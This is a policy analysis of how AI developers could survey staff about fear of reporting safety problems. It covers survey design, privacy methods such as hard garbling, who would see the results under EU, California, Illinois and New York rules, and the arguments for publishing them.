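Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees, 60% of them answer, and 20% of those who answer, or 120 people, report fear. The true share of employees who are afraid would be 12% if none of the 400 who did not answer are afraid, and 52% if all of them are. Neither extreme is likely, but if the people who did not answer were twice as likely to be afraid as those who did, the true share would be 28%, compared with the 20% the survey found.

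The upper limit of 52% also holds only if everyone who answered was honest. The lower limit is safer, because few people have a reason to invent a fear of reprisal, although someone with a grievance might. The developer could therefore say with some confidence that at least one employee in eight or nine was afraid, but not that four in five were unafraid.

A better score the following year might not mean that anything had improved. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 employees are afraid, and 60 of them leave. The company replaces them with 60 people who have not yet seen anyone punished. The share who are afraid falls from 20% to 14%, even though the company treats people as it did before.

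Merging a small team's answers with those of a larger group can also hide fear in the small team. Suppose that six of the eight people who test models for dangerous abilities are afraid to report problems. The survey reports results only for groups of at least ten, so the analyst merges their answers with those of 92 colleagues, five of whom are afraid. The report shows that 11% of the 100 people are afraid. An executive would probably find that reassuring, although three-quarters of one of the company's most important safety teams are afraid.

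Lowering the minimum to eight would reveal the problem, but the team's manager would also learn that any given member was probably one of the six. Publishing results for the whole department and for the other 92 people would be just as revealing, because anyone could subtract one from the other to work out the team's results.

An outside firm that holds the original answers could see the pattern without publishing it. If the 11 frightened people were spread at random among the 100, the chance that six or more would be in that team is about 1 in 100,000. Without naming the team, the firm could tell the company that fear was concentrated in part of the department, and offer confidential interviews to everyone in the department.

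### Would stronger anonymity help?

Better privacy protection does not always produce more admissions. For *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate* (2014), Murdoch, Simon and colleagues mailed a questionnaire about sexual assault and other traumas to 324 male veterans of the 1990–91 Gulf War era. They randomly assigned the men to three levels of privacy. Some got a form with a visible identifying code, some returned an unmarked form in a numbered envelope, and some returned an unmarked form in an unmarked envelope, with a separate postcard to show they had replied.

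Response rates were similar, between 56% and 63%. The share of respondents who reported sexual abuse ranged from 13.6% to 33.3%, and the highest figure came from the men with the numbered envelopes, who did not have the most privacy. The researchers suggest that the level of privacy may have had more effect on which men replied than on how honestly they answered. Similarly, if an AI developer's own survey finds less fear than one by an outside group such as AIWI, both sets of answers could be honest but come from different people.

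The veterans study also included a way to learn about people who did not reply. Each form carried a code for broad facts that many veterans shared, such as age group and branch of service, so the researchers could compare those who answered with those who did not, without identifying anyone. They disguised the code as part of a return address, which would be a bad idea at an AI developer because staff would quickly discover it. An openly explained code, such as "research staff, more than two years' service", could serve the same purpose.

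More encouraging evidence comes from a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,245 of its workers by phone about harassment by their supervisors, with a response rate of 63%. Some workers answered ordinary direct questions. For others, the researchers used "hard garbling", in which the survey system keeps every "yes" but randomly changes some "no" answers to "yes". A worker whose "yes" leaked could then say that the system had changed their answer.

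Hard garbling, which let workers deny their answers, increased reports of threatening behavior by 45%, from 9.9% under direct questioning. Reports of physical and sexual harassment rose almost fourfold, from under 2%. Leaving out questions about the worker's team and supervisor, which made answers harder to trace, had much less effect, as did friendly conversation before the questions began.

The analyst can still recover the overall rate. Suppose 600 AI employees answer a question about fear, and the system changes 20% of the "no" answers. If 180 people say they are afraid, 84 of the other 420 also go down as afraid, for a total of 264, or 44%. The analyst subtracts 20% from 44% and divides the result by the 80% of "no" answers that the system leaves alone:

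(0.44 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.30

This gives the correct figure of 30%, but the margin of error grows from about 3.7 points to 5.0. The protection is also incomplete, because in this example 68% of the people recorded as afraid had actually said they were. That share would be higher in a team where nearly everyone is afraid.

VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023) explains that an employer should respond to such answers only with mild measures, such as training or a closer annual review, because some are false by design. That limit would suit a survey about fear, which should not lead directly to anyone's dismissal.

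AI staff might not respond as the garment workers did. Deniability may matter less to them, because reporting fear of reprisal, unlike reporting a threat, may not accuse a particular supervisor. AI engineers would also realize that a system that changes answers could keep the originals. The method would probably work only if an outside firm ran it and let employees inspect the code.

Among the Bangladeshi teams in which at least one worker reported threats, only 17% had a second worker who did. A developer that acted only when several members of a team reported fear could therefore overlook a manager who had frightened one person.

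### Six questions for an AI developer

The following draft questions distinguish between reporting one's own error, challenging a release and going outside the company. A developer should first try them on a few employees to find out how people understand them.

| Question | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1. If I made a mistake that spoiled a safety test, I could report it without harming my career here. | Reporting one's own error |
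| 2. I could tell my manager that a model is not ready for release without harming my career here. | Challenging a release close to home |
| 3. I could tell the executives who decide on releases that a model is not ready without harming my career here. | Challenging a release higher up |
| 4. I could take a serious safety concern to a government agency without harming my career here. | Going outside the company |
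| 5. I know what I am allowed to tell an outside safety evaluator. | Whether the rules on disclosure are clear |
| 6. In the past year, have you decided not to report a safety problem? If so, what was it about, and why did you keep it to yourself? | Silence that has already happened |

Employees would answer the first five items on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with a separate "don't know". The first four end in the same words, so differences in the answers should come from the situations described, not the phrasing. "Harming my career" covers a poor assignment or a smaller grant of shares as well as dismissal. It also avoids the word "fear", which some people would not use to describe why they keep quiet.

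Questions 2 and 3 differ only in who hears the objection. Crews and engineers in the earlier cases trusted the managers nearest to them more than those higher up, and the employees Detert and Treviño interviewed also talked about leaders two to five levels above them. A question about "management" would not distinguish immediate managers from senior leaders.

For question 6, employees would choose the type of problem and their reasons for staying silent from lists. The problem could be their own mistake, a colleague's work or a release decision. The reasons should include fear of losing their job or shares, too little evidence, a feeling that someone else should speak up, doubt that anything would change, and uncertainty about what the rules allow. This is the most useful of the six questions because it asks about something people did. It is also the most dangerous to answer truthfully, so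 it is the best candidate for hard garbling, at least for the initial yes or no.

The developer should report each question separately. Lamar University's *Sample Safety Culture Survey Report*, written for offshore companies, groups its results under topics such as "Environment for Raising Concerns". A single score per topic could hide the differences these questions are meant to find. Suppose 80% of staff agree with question 2, 45% with question 1 and 30% with question 4. The average of 52% would seem mediocre but not alarming. The separate figures would show that at least 35% of staff said they could challenge their manager over a release but did not agree that it was safe to report their own mistake.

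### What to collect alongside the survey

An outside firm should run the survey and keep the original answers. BP's panel and Norway's regulator both used outside firms. The contract should bar the developer from seeing individual answers, and employees should be able to read that clause. Using an outside firm removes employees' most obvious reason to lie, but it isn't a complete solution because the developer still pays the firm and may hire it again.

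The same firm should interview people who have left, ideally a few months later, when they have less to fear from a former manager. It could ask them the same six questions and whether fear of reporting contributed to their decision to leave. Some leavers will be resentful, and others will be careful because they still own shares, so the firm should keep their answers separate from the survey's percentages. If 15 of 40 leavers describe the same executive punishing people for bad news, that is important information for the company regardless of the survey's results.

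The developer should also track how many safety reports staff make, how many it resolves and how long that takes. The number of reports means little on its own, because staff can inflate it with invented ones, as workers on the Deepwater Horizon did with START cards.

A better measure is how the company learned of each mistake. Suppose 50 serious errors in safety tests come to light in a year. The people who made them reported 10, and colleagues and automatic checks found the other 40. If the next year's total is also 50 but people report 30 of their own errors, they are probably less afraid. The count of resolved reports should include only cases where the developer fixed the problem or told the person who reported it why it would not. Otherwise managers could improve the figure by closing cases.

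## Who would read an AI developer's survey

The executives who commissioned an AI developer's survey would largely decide who else read it. The main rules on frontier AI in the European Union, California, Illinois and New York do not require a developer to survey its staff or show anyone the results. Directors, auditors and regulators do get some related information under these rules, and a few of them could ask for the results if they knew a survey existed.

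### Line managers and executives

Line managers see whatever executives pass down to them. They can often fix a problem fastest, but they are also best able to guess who gave which answer. The safest choice therefore seems to be giving them only their whole department's results, without the written comments, even though some would then never learn that their own team was frightened.

Executives can do the most about a bad survey result, because they can change who approves a release or remove a manager who punishes people for bad news. They may also be the people staff are afraid of. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes a procedure Meta is developing for reports about AI risks, under which every report would ultimately reach an internal governance function, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. An employee with a concern about the chief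 AI officer would have good reason to hesitate before reporting it. The index gave OpenAI and Google full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, and gave Anthropic and Meta no marks.

Survey results need a similar way to reach the board without passing through executives. The simplest is for the outside firm to send the board its full results on the day it sends them to management. Otherwise directors may get a milder summary, as BP's refining executives may have received before the Texas City explosion.

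### The board and its safety committee

California's SB 53 requires large developers to let certain employees make anonymous internal reports of serious dangers to the public or breaches of the law. At least once a quarter, the developer must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses. According to the Future of Life Institute, the person who made the report must also get monthly updates on the investigation.

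This channel is only for employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger they report has to come from a catastrophic risk, which California defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A researcher who spoiled a safety test and hid it would rarely have anything to report, so the quarterly file could be empty even at a company where many people conceal ordinary mistakes.

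Directors also see only the reports that people made. Suppose they receive 12 reports in a year, and a survey finds that 6% of 2,000 respondents decided not to report a safety problem that year. That is 120 people, or ten for every report the board saw. Directors would not learn this from any other document they routinely receive.

A board could respond by asking for the survey every year, tying executives' bonuses to how they act on the results, or hiring its own investigators. How much it could achieve depends on the company. OpenAI is controlled by a nonprofit foundation, whose Safety and Security Committee oversees safety across the whole group. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, chooses a growing share of the directors. Google DeepMind is part of a much larger company, and so is xAI, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026.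 The parent companies' directors might see only a group-wide result, which the answers of a few thousand AI staff would barely affect.

### The European code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms specific to the most capable models. Measure 8.3 gives seven example indicators of a healthy risk culture (European Commission, 2025). One is that "anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks", know how to raise them and understand the company's safety framework.

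Since these are only examples, a company can follow the code without running a survey. The code sets no passing score and does not specify who should run the survey or how often. The suggested question is also an easy one, because a developer's staff, like the Deepwater Horizon's crew, could be comfortable raising concerns and still be afraid to admit their own mistakes.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed.

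Signatories do not have to send survey results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. They must send it a report on each new model. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, lists risk estimates, test results and outside evaluators' findings among the required contents, but nothing about staff surveys.

The AI Office could probably ask for the results anyway. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation, so that they can show these to the office on request. The glossary includes the commitment on risk culture in a company's "governance mitigations". The wording leaves room for a developer to argue that survey answers are neither a process nor a decision. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include requests for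 information, began on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Those powers include recalling a model, but a bad survey would hardly justify a recall. The office would be more likely to ask what staff had reported about a particular release and how the company responded. It would be in a better position if staff could also write to it directly. The experts who led the chapter's drafting recommended that the office set up its own whistleblower channel, because they thought existing legal protections were too limited.

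### State laws and outside auditors

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect the same day. The table compares both laws with SB 53 and the European code.

| | EU code | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | New York RAISE Act |
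|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff survey | An example of good practice | Not required | Not among the listed duties | Not required |
| Anonymous internal reporting | Not required, but active reporting channels are an example of good practice | Required | Required | Not required |
| Updates to the person who reported | Not specified | Monthly | Monthly | None |
| Staff reports to officers and directors | Not specified | Quarterly | Quarterly | None |
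| Independent audit | External assurance "as appropriate" | None | Yearly, from 2028 | None |

The Illinois and California laws look nearly the same on the anonymous process and the quarterly summaries, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents both as going beyond California's approach. Illinois's main addition is the audit, which starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Illinois employees can also use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline.

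The auditor will check whether the developer meets its obligations, including the obligation to publish a safety framework. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the subjects the framework has to cover, which include risk assessment, cybersecurity and "internal governance" but not safety culture. An auditor could still treat a survey as evidence of whether internal governance works, since a rule that lets anyone object to a release does little good if people are afraid to use it. But a developer could argue that the auditor was going beyond the law.

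If a developer promised a yearly survey in its own framework, the auditor would have to check that the survey took place. SB 315 has rules on publishing audit reports, so the public might learn if it had not. But the promise would create a legal risk in New York, so a cautious lawyer would advise running the survey without promising it. The attorney general there can seek up to $1 million for a first violation if a large developer fails to follow its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

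The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the framework to describe "internal governance practices" but does not otherwise address safety culture. It contains nothing on staff surveys or reporting channels, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it has no whistleblower provisions. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

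Under the act, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive, normally every three months, confidential summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The office may also consider requiring developers to report or publish other information that would help safety and transparency. It could plausibly add a short staff survey to the confidential summaries this way, although nothing suggests it plans to.

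### Shareholders

Shareholders normally learn about a staff survey only if the company chooses to mention it. Under US securities rules adopted in 2020, listed companies must describe any material workforce measures they use to manage the business. Companies often say that they survey employees but don't disclose the results.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, contains the prospectus for the company's stock market listing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists ten main points from it, on the company's finances, business plans, approach to risk and control. None concerns a staff survey, but the prospectus may still mention one, because a list of main points would seldom include a sentence about employee surveys.

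Investors who read a bad result could sell their shares, question the directors or vote against them. At Anthropic, outside investors' votes would count for little. As Mowshowitz reads it, the founders will largely run the company through a special class of share, and the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Employees therefore have more power as shareholders than most outside investors, which is another reason to show them the results.

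Shareholders also have a different interest in a survey than a safety committee does. They may worry that frightened staff will leave or sue, but might be content with a company that releases models quickly because nobody objects.

### The Future of Life Institute as an outside assessor

Among these readers, only the Future of Life Institute has set a passing score. In its July 2026 index, the institute describes good practice as at least one anonymized survey in which 70% or more of staff agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear". The institute also expects no credible case of retaliation in the past two years.

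The score is useful but not very demanding. The Deepwater Horizon would have failed with 46.3%, though its crew answered a harder question. Boeing would arguably have passed in 2016, when 71% of respondents were not concerned about the consequences of reporting pressure. A company at 68% could reach the 70% needed to pass by asking about "concerns" instead of "mistakes", without making anyone safer.

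The institute's notes on the nine companies it graded cover dismissals, lawsuits and leaks, but cite no survey results from any of them. Its questionnaire to the companies has 16 questions on whistleblowing, none of which asks whether they survey their staff. The institute could easily add that question, and a refusal to answer would be informative.

Five of the nine companies completed the questionnaire. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing section, and Google DeepMind answered that nothing had changed since the previous year. Anthropic had now published its policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework. Meta said its policy was available to staff but not public. OpenAI, which had set no deadlines in 2025, now promised to acknowledge a report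 within seven days and give an update within 30.

The institute scored the quality of each company's policy out of 10. Anthropic got 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, and the other five got 1.0 or less. All nine scored zero for measuring how well their reporting systems work, which would include tracking retaliation and whether people who reported were satisfied. The institute gives a zero when it finds no information, so some companies may have such figures but not publish them.

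The index can miss a change in how staff feel because it relies mostly on published documents and news. It stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, four months before the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees, and had recorded only one new case at OpenAI since the previous edition. A survey that spring might have shown whether staff were already afraid.

### The staff themselves

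None of the four sets of rules entitles employees to see the results of a survey they answered. An employee who reports a danger under SB 53 or SB 315 gets monthly updates on that report, and the European code suggests reminding workers of the company's whistleblower policy once a year.

From a bad result, an employee who had blamed their own silence on timidity might learn that, say, 40% of colleagues were also afraid to speak up, and several of them could then raise a problem together. Staff could also press executives to set a date for changes. The result could discourage people too, since a new employee who reads that 40% are afraid may conclude that the fear is justified. But withholding the result would probably be worse, because people who answered the survey would notice, and fewer would answer the next one.

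Once 3,000 employees have the results, a journalist is likely to have them too. To reduce the risk that a survey about fear of reprisal leads to a leak investigation, a developer should show its staff only the results it is prepared to see in a newspaper, and tell them in writing that they may discuss those results.

### Arguments for and against publication

The best argument for publishing is that it makes a bad result harder to ignore. If BP in 2005 or Boeing in 2016 had known that it would have to publish a second set of results a year later, its executives would have had a stronger reason to act on the first.

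Publishing the survey would also let outsiders compare companies. *Call on AI companies* argues that nobody can assess a whistleblowing policy neutrally if the company keeps it private, and the same applies to a claim that staff feel free to speak. The comparison would be useful to an engineer choosing between job offers, an insurer, or a regulator deciding which company to inspect.

Small differences between developers would mean little, but a newspaper would still rank the companies by them. Suppose 500 people answer at each of two developers, and 70% feel safe at one and 65% at the other. If the respondents were random samples, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about -1 to 11 points, which includes zero.

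The most serious objection to publishing the results is that people may answer less candidly. Employees who own shares or believe in the company's mission might not want to give critics an unfavorable result. Suppose 300 of 1,000 respondents are afraid, and publication leads 100 of them to hide it. The reported figure falls from 30% to 20%, and the company appears to have improved when it has only announced that it will publish. Managers could make this worse by reminding their teams, just before the survey opens, how much the score matters.

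Companies could also quote only their best figures, as Boeing's chief executive did before Congress. New York's law forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. An accurate percentage from a badly chosen question would probably be allowed. Publishing the whole questionnaire, the response rate and every answer would prevent most such selective quoting.

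Legal exposure is a weaker objection to publishing than it seems, because courts can usually obtain unpublished surveys too. The summary of Transocean's review ended up in the litigation over the oil spill. A published result could help a dismissed employee argue that retaliation was common, or help the victims of an accident show that the company had been warned. Secrecy mostly delays this exposure, and the company loses the chance to show that it responded. The main danger is that lawyers will advise executives not to run a survey at all, or to put it under legal privilege, where even the safety team may not see it.

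### What the English health service's survey suggests

England's National Health Service (NHS) has published a staff survey every year since 2003. Outside contractors collect the answers. The NHS publishes the results of each question for each hospital trust (a public body that runs one or more hospitals), next to those of similar organizations. The health care regulator, the Care Quality Commission, uses the results to help monitor hospitals. More than 700,000 people answered in 2024, about half of those invited.

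In that survey, about 62% agreed that they felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them in their organization, but only about half were confident that the organization would address the concern. Slightly more than 70% agreed with a narrower statement, that they would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice. The NHS would meet the Future of Life Institute's standard on the narrower statement but not on the broader one.

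These answers are evidence against the fear that publication makes a survey worthless. Almost four in ten respondents did not say that they felt safe, although anyone could look up their employer's results. Some might have been franker in a private survey, but the published figures cannot show how many. Hospital staff are also harder to identify from survey results than AI researchers would be, because a trust with 8,000 employees has hundreds of nurses, while a developer's specialist teams can be very small. A bad score could also reduce the value of any shares AI researchers hold in their employer, a concern that nurses do not have.

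The survey gives less support to the idea that publication forces employers to improve. The national figure for feeling safe to speak up changed by only about a point between 2021 and 2024. It might have fallen without publication, since these were hard years for the health service. Some trusts may also have improved while others got worse. But the national figure gives little sign that publishing scores reduces fear quickly.

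The comparisons work because every trust has to take part and asks the same questions. If AI developers published voluntarily, those with good scores would have the most reason to publish, and those with bad scores could stay out, as four of the nine companies did with the institute's questionnaire. An average of the published results would then understate how frightened the industry's employees were.

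A regulator could avoid this by requiring every large developer to ask the same few questions through an outside firm. Developers would publish the company-wide answers and confidentially send the regulator the results by department. Norway's offshore regulator does something similar, publishing industry figures and sending each platform's results only to the company. A small team's answers would stay out of the newspapers, but someone outside the company could still notice them.
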